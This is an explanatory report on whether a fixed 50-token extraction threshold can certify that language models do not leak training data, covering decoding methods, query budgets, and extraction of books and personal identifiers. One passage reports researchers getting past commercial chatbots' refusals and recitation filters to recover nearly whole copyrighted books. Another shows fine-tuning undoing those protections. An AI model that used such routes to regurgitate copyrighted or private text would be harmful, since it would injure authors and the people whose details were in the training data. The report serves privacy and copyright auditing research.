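# Can a fixed extraction threshold certify that a model does not leak training data?

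## What is an extraction threshold, and what would it have to show to count as a certificate?

An extraction threshold is a rule for judging whether a language model leaks its training text. A model passes if a specified test recovers no run of training text longer than L consecutive tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and L is usually 50, roughly 25 English words. Training text often includes personal details, confidential documents and copyrighted books, and a model can reproduce some of it word for word when given the right prompt.

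A numerical limit appeals to developers, regulators and courts. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), for instance, a US federal judge gave weight to evidence that Meta's Llama models would output no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. A certificate that a model does not leak makes a much larger claim, that a stated kind of leakage stays below a stated level for every record and every attacker in scope. How much larger it is depends on details of the test that the phrase "no more than 50 tokens" leaves out.

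### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in each training passage. A model trained on fairy tales, for example, will probably continue "once upon a" with "time" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). To produce text, a program feeds the model a prompt and receives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding method picks one token, the program adds it to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding, the simplest method, always picks the most probable token.

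This procedure does not distinguish learning how English works from memorizing a particular page. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out that the best possible solution to the training task, taken literally, is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Models fall well short of that, but all large ones memorize some of their training data.

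Lawyers and engineers had been using the word "memorization" in conflicting senses, so Cooper and Grimmelmann defined it. On their definition, a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when someone could reconstruct a substantial part of it from the model, exactly or nearly so. "Reconstruction" here means getting the text out by any means, including prompting. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is any output of a copy, whether or not the user wanted one.

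Memorization happens during training and stays in the weights, while extraction and regurgitation happen later, when somebody uses the model. Anyone who tests a model by prompting it sees only its outputs and has to infer what it has memorized. If the model reproduces a training passage that is too long and particular to have come out by chance, that is strong evidence of memorization. Failure to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized it, because extracting it may take a prompt that nobody tried.

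Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish the model from the system around it. A commercial chatbot combines a model with an interface and, often, filters on inputs and outputs. Its developer can stop the chatbot from regurgitating text that the model still contains. A threshold for the chatbot and a threshold for the bare weights are therefore different rules, even if both use the number 50.

### The prefix-suffix test

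The standard way to look for memorized text is the prefix-suffix test. A tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the other 50. The usual definition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, the training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. The phone number is far shorter than the 50-token answers the paper tests.

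A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls the same idea KL-extractability, for K tokens in and L tokens out, and describes it as the most widely adopted measure of verbatim memorization. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorization. Text is *discoverably* memorized if the model completes it when prompted with the true preceding words from the training set. It is *extractably* memorized if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that produces it. Developers can test for the first kind because they hold the training data, while outsiders usually have to guess what it contains. Later papers and model reports mostly call the first kind "discoverable extraction".

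An older notion, k-eidetic memorization, concerns how rare the text is. In the 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues call a string k-eidetic memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most k training examples. (This k has nothing to do with the k tokens of context above.) They studied OpenAI's GPT-2 and counted each web page as one example, so a string repeated many times on a single page still has k = 1. The text of a common software licence, which appears on thousands of pages, is memorized only in a weak and mostly harmless sense. Privacy researchers worry about text like a private person's phone number that appears on one page. The prefix-suffix test alone does not distinguish these two cases.

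### How 50 became the usual number

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2020) sets no minimum length in its definition of memorization. It notes that memorizing a longer string is worse, but leaves length out for simplicity. Fifty tokens appears only in one of its six methods for ranking suspicious outputs, which averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 50 tokens. The paper says this width was chosen after a cursory search and some manual inspection. Of 1,800 candidates picked from 600,000 GPT-2 samples of 256 tokens each, 604 were confirmed as training text. These included names, phone numbers and random identifiers, many of them only a few tokens long.

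The number 50 took on its present role in a 2022 paper, in which Carlini and colleagues prompted models with all but the last 50 tokens of a training passage and counted a hit only if the model produced all 50 exactly. Fifty tokens averaged 127 characters or 25 words in their corpus, well over the length of a typical English sentence. Nasr and colleagues then gave the choice an empirical basis by measuring how much text a large training set shared by accident with news articles written after the set was created. Leaving out direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be extremely conservative.

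The number was meant to prevent false alarms, and recent measurements support this caution. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from after its training cutoff. With 10-token answers, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the later ones. With 50-token answers, the figures were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, and the single match among the later passages turned out to be text that was in the training data.

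A 50-token match is good evidence of copying. An extraction threshold treats the absence of such a match as evidence that the model is safe, but the researchers who settled on 50 never designed it for that. Cooper and colleagues describe their field as preferring to miss memorized text rather than claim too much, and a test built on that preference will by design overlook shorter leaks. They also state that a passage's failure to clear their own threshold is not evidence against memorization. A companion legal analysis, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), also states that successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but that failed extraction does not necessarily imply that no memorization occurred.

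### Where length limits appear now

Laboratories use the 50-token test in the reports that accompany new models. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's researchers drew a large sample of training text spread uniformly across corpora, prompted the model with 50 tokens and checked the next 50. They reported rates of exact and approximate matches and found much less memorization than in earlier Google models. They saw no personal information in the matching outputs, which they say puts its rate below their detection thresholds. They also cite earlier reports with such audits, including those for PaLM, Gemini and Llama. The first *Gemma* (2024) report called discoverable memorization a reasonable upper bound, but this is true only in a limited sense. The tester has the true prefix, which an ordinary attacker lacks, but the test misses text that needs a longer or different prompt.

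These rates have no pass mark. An extraction threshold adds one, and the strict reading of "no more than 50 tokens" sets the permitted rate at zero. Researchers have not settled on 50 tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that researchers often accept 32-token answers as valid evidence, though 50 is more common. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual range as 25 to 50. In October 2026, *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still used 32-token answers, after prompts of 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and measured the probability of the true answer instead of checking for a match.

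Output filters apply a length limit to the finished text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, reportedly uses a limit of 150 characters. That is about 59 tokens at the rate of 127 characters to 50 tokens given above. The paper proposes a stricter filter, BloomScrub, which stores every 25-character string of a protected corpus in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can wrongly report a match but never misses a real one. BloomScrub looks up each stretch of the model's answer and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. A second model then rewrites any quotation above the limit, which was 50 or 100 characters in the experiments. If several rounds of rewriting fail, the system declines to answer.

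Some training methods discourage long copies without strictly preventing them. The Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves a subset of tokens out of the training objective, so a model that begins to copy a passage has to guess the missing tokens and tends to diverge from the text. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, class such token dropout as a partial remedy that often fails on heavily duplicated text. They studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and found that a model's tendency to reproduce fragments of four to six tokens rises before it reproduces whole passages. Stopping training when that score passed a set level reduced memorization with little loss in performance, and adding a penalty on such fragments to the training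 objective reduced it by up to 40 percent. Neither step caps the length of a copy, but their test for memorization did use fixed lengths, with prompts of 12, 16 and 20 tokens and a 20-token answer.

### The settings inside a threshold rule

"No more than 50 tokens" sounds complete. To apply it, a tester has to make at least seven decisions. Suppose the tester draws a sample S of training passages and finds, for each one, the longest run of training text that the test recovers. The model passes if

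(number of passages in S with a recovered run longer than L) ÷ (number of passages in S) ≤ r

where r is the permitted failure rate. The formula is simple, and nearly all the difficulty sits in the words "the test recovers".

| Setting | What the tester has to decide | Choices in current or published use |
|---|---|---|
| Length L | How long a run counts, and in what unit | 20, 32 or 50 tokens; 50, 100 or 150 characters |
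| Match rule | Exact or near-verbatim; against the true continuation or the whole corpus | Exact 50-token answer; longest common run; a few wrong tokens allowed |
| Prompts | How long, and from where in a document | 12 to 5,000 tokens of true prefix; short snippets of web text |
| Decoding method | How to choose each next token | Greedy; beam search; random sampling |
| Query budget | How many attempts | One per passage; billions of generated tokens |
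| Sample | Which training text to try | Uniform; weighted towards duplicated text; one whole book |
| Permitted failure rate r | How many hits still count as a pass | Rarely stated |

The rule seems to fix only one setting, length, and it fixes that loosely. Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so 50 tokens can be a different amount of text for different models. The usual test also doesn't match the rule exactly. Nasr and colleagues flag runs of 50 tokens or more, so a model that is clean by their count has shown no run longer than 49. The prefix-suffix test records only whether the model got all 50 tokens right, not how long a run it copied, so a model that copies 49 tokens and errs on the last scores the same as one that copies nothing.

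The match rule can double the result. Carlini and colleagues usually counted a hit only if the model produced the true continuation of the prompt. When they instead counted any output that appeared somewhere in the training set, as the Stanford definition does, the share of hits on passages repeated 100 times rose from 15.8 to 32.6 percent. The result also depends on whether the match must be exact. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, one output that Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce follows a *Times* article for paragraphs, but reads "its yellow cabs" where the article has "its signature yellow cabs". Under an exact rule, the match ends at the missing word and a new one starts after it.

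Prompt length had a similar effect in the same 2022 experiments. The six-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* varies prompts from 50 to 5,000 tokens and also moves the point in the document where the prompt begins. A tester who fixes the prompt at 50 tokens assumes, perhaps without noticing, that attackers know no more of the document than that.

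The effect of the decoding method on extraction varies between studies. Carlini and colleagues found that beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations at once, extracted just under two percentage points more on average than greedy decoding. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested 1,000 passages from a public extraction benchmark, each present only once in the training data and split into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token answer. The study generated 20 candidate answers per prompt and kept the likeliest. The share of exact recoveries ranged from 38.8 to 50.7 percent depending only on the decoding method. With random sampling, the result also depends on the number of attempts. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) builds random sampling into a separate way of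 measuring extraction.

That number, the query budget, has no natural limit. Nasr and colleagues generated one billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an openly available model, and found 591,475 different 50-token sequences from its training data. With 500 times as much output, they found more than 30 million.

How much a model can leak and still pass depends on the sample tested and the extraction rate permitted. The 65 percent above comes from a sample weighted towards text that appears many times in the training data. On a uniform sample, the same model completed only 7 percent of passages, even with 950 tokens of context. The 7 percent is closer to the rate for an average passage, and the 65 percent to the rate for duplicated ones. A low rate can still mean a large amount of memorized text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the model had memorized at least 1 percent of its training set of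 about 800 gigabytes, which is about eight gigabytes of text.

Cooper and colleagues formally define an extraction procedure as a fixed combination of model, decoding policy, rule for choosing prompts, scoring method and rule for interpreting the score. Any claim about extraction applies only to the procedure used, so a negative result under one procedure doesn't rule out extraction under another. A threshold rule that specifies only a length therefore covers many different tests, and the same model can pass some and fail others.

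### What a certificate has to claim

A certificate against leakage has four blanks to fill in: which records it protects, against which attackers, to what level, and with what confidence. Put as a formula, it states that for every record x in a set R, and every attacker A in a class of attackers,

Pr[A recovers x from the model] ≤ δ

and it gives the chance that the evidence for this statement is misleading. Two words in the statement, "every" and "every", carry most of the weight.

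A low average extraction rate does not protect a person whose medical letter is in the training set if that letter can be extracted. Many researchers had assumed that large models would not leak, because GPT-2's error on its training text was only about 10 percent lower than on new text. In their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless extracted individual training examples, because the model had memorized some passages far more than the average one. A sample of 50,000 sequences, the size used in the 2022 study, makes up at most 0.02 percent of the training set, so nearly every record in the certificate's scope goes untested.

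Attackers differ in what they know and what they can do. One may have the first half of a document, while another may know only a name. Some can send a hundred prompts, and others can download an open model's weights and run it for months without the developer's filters. A test simulates one attacker using one procedure. The level δ should track harm, but length measures harm only roughly, since a leaked password may be four tokens long and 60 tokens of a famous speech may hurt nobody. A pass reported on its own also gives no level of confidence in the result.

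BloomScrub is one of two recent methods presented as certified. Its records are the documents in a listed corpus, and the attackers are all users of the filtered system. The level is zero verbatim quotations longer than a set number of characters. The confidence is close to complete, because a Bloom filter never misses a stored string and the system can always decline to answer. This is a real certificate, but a narrow one. It doesn't cover documents missing from the list or anyone who has the model without the filter, and Zhang and colleagues say that their steps do not ensure total compliance.

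Cooper and colleagues' test compares a suspect passage with passages that the model cannot have seen, and it bounds the probability of wrongly declaring the suspect passage memorized. With 5,000 comparison passages, the lowest error rate it can certify is 1 in 5,001. This bound is useful to a plaintiff who wants to prove copying, but not to a developer who wants to prove the absence of copying, because the test puts no upper limit on how much memorized text it misses.

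### The case for a fixed rule

Still, a fixed rule has practical advantages over more ambitious methods, the first being that it takes less compute. Carlini and colleagues estimated that running the prefix-suffix test on the whole training set of their largest model would take more than 30 GPU-years on the hardware of the time, while a sample of 50,000 passages took a few hours. The main alternatives they considered were worse. Some required training hundreds or thousands of models with and without particular records, which no developer will do for a model that costs many millions of dollars to train once.

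A fixed rule is also repeatable. Greedy decoding is not random, so two laboratories using the same weights, prompts and settings should get the same answer, apart from small numerical differences. Software now makes the test easy to run. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit from Meta that runs extraction tests with configurable decoding, among other attacks, and lets an auditor apply different thresholds to stored results without repeating the computation that produced them. A regulator could publish the configuration file along with the rule.

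A fixed threshold is also useful in disputes. If a regulator fixes the settings in advance, a developer cannot choose them after seeing the results. A failure is easy to show to a judge or a journalist by putting the model's output next to the original, as the *Times* did in a 127-page exhibit to its complaint. The prefix-suffix test also gives the tester the true opening of each passage, which few outsiders have. In the 2022 paper, Carlini and colleagues argue that a proper audit probably has to prompt with training data, because nobody knows another way to reach text that surfaces only after a long, specific context. A model that does badly on this test has a problem regardless of how disputes over definitions are settled.

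The weak point is that developers have an incentive to prepare for a published test. They could filter out runs of exactly the forbidden length or limit the length of users' prompts, and Carlini and colleagues mention the second as a sensible precaution. Either step may reduce real leakage, but it will reduce measured leakage by more.

A single extraction number can mislead when it is used to compare models, which is often the main reason for wanting one. Google's researchers first compared Gemma with the older PaLM models by an established method and found that Gemma memorized much less. But Gemma's training data overlapped less with the text used in that comparison, and when they estimated memorization across all the training data, the rates were comparable. Rankings can also change with the number of queries. Nasr and colleagues found that Pythia 1.4B appeared to have memorized more than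 the larger GPT-Neo 6B when they made fewer queries. After tens of billions of queries, the smaller model was running out of new memorized text and the larger one was not, so the earlier ranking would have been wrong.

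## How much does the result depend on how one tries to extract the text?

The prefix-suffix test usually generates one completion per passage by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and records whether the completion matches the original text. But a language model gives every possible continuation some probability, and many commercial services sample from those probabilities. A passage can therefore fail the greedy test and still appear regularly in ordinary use. The result also depends on the prompt, the number of attempts and any further training the model has had.

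### Why one greedy completion misses text

Suppose a tester prompts a model with the start of a passage and hopes to recover the next 50 tokens. When the model samples at random, the chance p that it produces all 50 is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the tester draws n samples independently, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The passage therefore appears at least once with probability

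1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 at 49 of the 50 steps, but at the remaining step gives it 0.4 and a rival token 0.6. Greedy decoding always picks the rival, so repeating the test never recovers the passage. A random sample recovers it with probability 0.4 × 0.95⁴⁹, or about 3.2 percent. The chance that at least one sample succeeds is about 28 percent with 10 samples and about 96 percent with 100.

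Greedy decoding can also make a passage look easier to extract than it is. If the correct token has a probability of 0.95 at all 50 steps, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while random sampling does so only 7.7 percent of the time.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, the paper that introduced this way of counting, gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with a public training set. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token answer. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose another and diverged from the answer, although every other correct token ranked first. Top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k likeliest tokens (here 40), reproduced the whole answer 16.2 percent of the time.

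Measuring p costs no more than the greedy test. The tester runs the true passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each correct token and multiplies. The researchers checked the formula against 1,000 real samples for each of 250 passages, and the two agreed. A tester can also work backwards to the number of samples that gives a chance q of at least one hit:

n ≥ log(1 − q) ÷ log(1 − p)

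For the 3.2 percent passage above, 22 samples give a better than even chance.

The researchers then applied the method to 10,000 passages from the Enron email corpus, which is part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from Pythia 2.8B. With top-k sampling and no limit on the number of samples, the rate levelled off at 9.04 percent, nearly seven times as high. For Pythia 12B the two figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. The rate levels off because top-k sampling gives zero probability to any token outside the 40 most likely, so it can never produce a passage that contains one. A different decoding method would have a different maximum rate.

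With enough samples, a model might produce a passage by luck without having memorized it. To check for this, the researchers ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails from a spam dataset that Pythia was not trained on. They counted a passage as extractable if it had at least a 10 percent chance of appearing in the samples. Almost none were extractable until the budget passed 50,000 samples per passage. Even at very large budgets, the rate stayed below 1 percent, compared with more than 5 percent for the training emails.

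### When a query budget protects anyone

A small sampling budget can make a model appear to leak less than greedy decoding does. If a tester counts a passage only when it is 99.9 percent likely to appear within the budget, the sampled extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B does not reach the greedy rate until the budget passes 169 samples. A developer who limits each user to a few attempts can therefore fairly say that the greedy rate overstates what that user is likely to see. But a limit per user does not limit the total number of attempts. If users together sent a passage's opening words a million times, and the passage had a 0.1 percent chance of appearing each time, it would come out about 1,000 times.

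Sampling helps an attacker only if they can tell which samples are correct. They can often check a phone or credit card number outside the model, so even a success rate of 1 in 100 may be enough. But for a page of an unpublished report, they may have nothing to compare the samples with.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can also change which of two models appears to leak more. Greedy decoding extracted more Enron passages from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training set. Under sampling, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of samples.

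An attacker who controls the decoding method may need fewer samples to extract a passage than its probability p implies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, start from the fact that in top-k sampling, a token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, because the first choice is at least as likely. Ten such tokens would push p below 1 in 1,000. A 50-token passage that comes out once in 1,000 samples therefore contains at most nine of them, and beam search has a good chance of finding it. According to the book study described below, beam search can sometimes recover such a passage, or something very close to it, in a single deterministic attempt.

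Cooper and colleagues measured extraction that allows for a few wrong tokens. For a 50-token answer and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences are within two substitutions of the original, and estimating their combined probability by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead ran a beam search restricted to the 40 most likely tokens at each step and added up the probabilities of the results within five edits of the true answer. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a match within five edits, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

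Greedy decoding with exact matching extracted 0.61 percent of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. Counting a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 1 in 1,000 raised the figure to 1.42 percent. Also allowing five edits raised it to 2.57 percent, more than four times the greedy figure. Rates on Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff stayed close to zero. Similarly, for one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the greedy completion from Llama 1 13B did not match the original exactly, but one random sample in seven did.

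### Whole books from open models

An average extraction rate over random passages can hide the fact that a model has memorized an entire book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* therefore measures books one at a time. It tests 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. It draws half of the 200 at random and selects popular books, obscure books and works by plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* for the other half.

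For each book, they took a 100-token window starting at every tenth character, used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would generate the other 50 under top-k sampling. They counted a window as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. Their coverage score is the share of a book's characters that fall inside the last 50 tokens of at least one extracted window.

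Most of the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the most, and its coverage was below 2 percent for most books but about 96.3 percent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly complete for George Orwell's *1984*. For 43 percent of the *Harry Potter* text, each attempt had at least a one in two chance of producing an exact copy. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, was below 0.4 percent for every model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, which is the kind of figure published in model reports.

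Models of similar size differed widely on the same book. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was about 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Coverage also depended on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the coverage of Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

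The researchers could not extract some parts of the training books at any prompt length they tried. They also ran the test on books published in 2025, which the Llama models could not have seen, and on Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. There they extracted only famous quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices, which appear in many other places.

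High coverage does not mean that someone without the book could extract it from the model, because the tester supplies the 50 tokens before each answer. To test a model without that help, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. With beam search, it produced almost the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case. Ma, Domingo and colleagues did much the same in *Memorization* for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, using the first 500 tokens and models from the Llama 3 70B family. Among other books, they had more success with more popular ones, probably because those appear more often in training data.

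### Email addresses and phone numbers

Personal details are much shorter than a page of a novel, and an attacker may want only one of them. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) took 500 documents from the Pile, the public training set of the Pythia models, 300 containing an email address and 200 a telephone number. For each document, Maricato prompted the model with the text just before the identifier, drew 32 random samples and checked whether any contained that exact identifier.

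A model may produce a very common address after almost any text, and an attacker would learn nothing about a particular document from it. So Maricato repeated each test with a prefix that did not belong to the document. A document counted as leaking only if its identifier appeared after its own prefix and not after the mismatched one.

By this standard, 83 of the 500 documents (16.6 percent) leaked from Pythia 6.9B, against 5.6 percent from the 410-million-parameter version. The share that the control ruled out stayed at about 6 percent for every model size. Email addresses leaked more often than telephone numbers, 21.3 percent against 9.5 percent in the largest model. When the text before the identifier was code, markup or configuration, 35.8 percent of documents leaked, against 12.1 percent when it was prose. Removing duplicated documents from the training set, a common remedy, made no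 measurable difference in Pythia 2.8B, although a test of 500 documents could have missed a small one.

These rates apply only to documents that contain an identifier and to attackers who already have the text that precedes it, so they do not give the leak rate for the Pile as a whole. They also leave out any leaks that more than 32 samples might have found. All 83 leaks are short enough that a 50-token threshold would miss them.

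Maricato also found that a longer prompt can replace extra samples. A related test measured how much of a document's continuation Pythia 2.8B recovered. With a 16-token prompt, it took about eight samples to come close to the result for 32 samples, while a 64-token prompt needed only one. An attacker can therefore compensate for a limit on attempts by using a longer prompt, unless the rule also accounts for prompt length.

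### Looking for other prompts

All the tests so far prompt the model with the true text before the passage. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, instead search automatically for other prompts that make the model output the passage exactly. They class the passage as memorized if the search finds enough prompts that differ from one another. The number required rises with the passage's length and with the model's tendency to complete it.

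Pythia 12B completed 46 percent of 95 famous quotations from their opening words, while the search classed 83 percent of them as memorized. The trend across model sizes also reversed. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, scored 67 percent on the ordinary completion test, well above the largest, but 20 percent under the search.

An optimized prompt might force a model to output any string, memorized or not. Dang and Mohaisen searched for prompts that would produce 1,000 strings of random tokens and found no prompt for any of them. They also changed up to two words in each of a set of famous quotations. By their measure, Pythia 6.9B had memorized 84 percent of the originals but only three of the 95 altered versions. The altered quotations are better evidence that the search detects memorized wording, because random tokens are an easy control. Famous quotations are a favourable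 case, though, because the web repeats them so often. On Wikipedia passages, the same method found about 2 percent memorized in the two largest models.

The search needs the target text and uses the model's internal calculations, so it suits a developer's own audit better than an outsider's attack. It helps in an audit because testing only true prefixes checks just one way of extracting the text, and an outsider may find another.

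### Models behind a service

Most people use a model through a company's service, where extraction is harder to measure. A chatbot usually answers a message instead of continuing it, so the ordinary completion test tends to fail even when the model has memorized the text. To measure how much memorization the conversational format alone can hide, Dang and Mohaisen tested the same weights, the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with and without the markers that normally surround each message. Their search classed 89.5 percent of the quotations as memorized without the markers and 20.0 percent with them.

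An outside tester also usually sees only the output text, not token probabilities, and cannot choose beam search. The provider may filter outputs or change the system without notice. Someone who has downloaded the weights has none of these problems and can run queries without anyone counting them.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the run that recovered the most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from each model. The costs cover only the main extraction run, not the preliminary attempts.

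| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, so the researchers did not need a jailbreak, an attack that overcomes a model's refusals. They still had to get past output filters, including one in Gemini that blocks the recitation of copyrighted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers needed 258 attempts to get past the refusals with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. The researchers note that this refusal ended their procedure and that GPT-4.1 may have memorized more.

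The same method gave much lower figures for most other books, usually 10 percent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, reproducing more than 94 percent of four books, two of them in copyright. The method recovered none of a novel published after the models' training cutoffs, as expected. A low percentage can still mean a long copy. The 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. Under a 50-token limit, all four models would fail on *Harry Potter*. On *A Game of Thrones*, the procedure recovered nothing from GPT-4.1 that met the 100-word standard, but the model could still fail the 50-token limit, because 100 words is well over 50 tokens and the count leaves out shorter copies.

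Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. Each comes from a single run, with settings chosen separately for each model to recover as much text as possible. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition altered the result for the same book considerably. All four models date from 2025, and the figures do not apply to their successors. The more lasting result for a threshold is that a deployed model with working refusals can still contain a nearly complete book.

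### What later fine-tuning brings back

Developers often sell fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a customer's own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether this weakens the barriers that stop a model from reproducing books. They first gave GPT-4o, as its developer served it, plot summaries from 81 copyrighted books, asked for the full passages and drew 100 samples for each. On average, 7.36 percent of a book's words fell inside a match of at least five words. The longest match was 26 words, so the model would have stayed within the 50-word limit that Meta relied on in *Kadrey*.

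They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami to expand plot summaries into full passages, and tested them on books by 32 other authors. Average coverage rose to 48.5 percent, and the longest single match ran to more than 460 words. Matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of that coverage, so the average somewhat overstates the effect. But a length limit depends on the long matches, and these were extensive in some books. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of *Coraline* in matches of 50 words or more.

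The fine-tuning data did not include the test books, so the copied text must have come from the original training. Fine-tuning on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf had a similar effect, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little. Liu and colleagues infer that training on text similar to the original corpus restores access to what the model memorized from it. Their results with Llama 3.1 405B support this. Meta released versions of the model from before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests and to refuse some of them. The researchers could extract a great deal from the earlier version and almost nothing from the instruction-trained one, but fine-tuning the latter on Murakami recovered most of the difference. Ma and colleagues likewise report that the protections in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 can be undone.

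Fine-tuning can also add new secrets to a model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. An attacker who knew the text before an identifier could recover at least half of the identifiers repeated 10 times from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions. VaultGemma 1B, whose developers limited the influence of individual sequences during its original training, did not reach it even at 50. A pass for the base model is therefore weak evidence about a version that a hospital or bank later trains on its own records, and a number of repetitions that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

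### What a pass can refer to

In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 passages, 100 have a 1 percent probability p of being extracted by one random sample, and the rest cannot be extracted at all. With one sample per passage, the auditor should expect one hit, but will find none and pass the model about 37 percent of the time. With 100 samples per passage, the auditor should expect to extract about 63 passages and will almost never pass the model, even though the weights, the passages and the 50-token limit are the same.

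So the result of an extraction threshold test applies only to the combination of model, method and query budget tested. The model means the version available on the test date, with its chat format, filters and any fine-tuning. The method includes the prompts, the decoding and the rule for counting a match.

The usefulness of a pass also depends on who controls those settings. A company that serves a model can limit queries, withhold fine-tuning and test the system as users will use it, so a pass can reflect real conditions until the company changes something. If the company releases the weights, anyone who has them can choose the settings and train the model further, and the company cannot recall the copies. A pass would then have to hold for every extraction method and budget, which no finite set of tests can cover.

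An auditor with access to token probabilities can at least remove the dependence on the number of samples by publishing the share of passages whose p exceeds 0.1 percent, 1 percent, 10 percent and so on, instead of a single pass or fail. A reader can then use the formula to estimate how much would come out in ten samples per passage, or in ten thousand. The estimate holds only for the prompts and decoding method used to compute those probabilities, so an auditor worried about attackers with longer excerpts has to repeat the calculation with longer prompts.

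## What does a limit on word-for-word copying miss?

Even an auditor who tries every prompt and decoding method can miss leaks by using a length limit, because the limit counts only unbroken runs of identical tokens. It misses long passages that contain a few changes and secrets too short to reach the limit.

### A copy with a few wrong tokens

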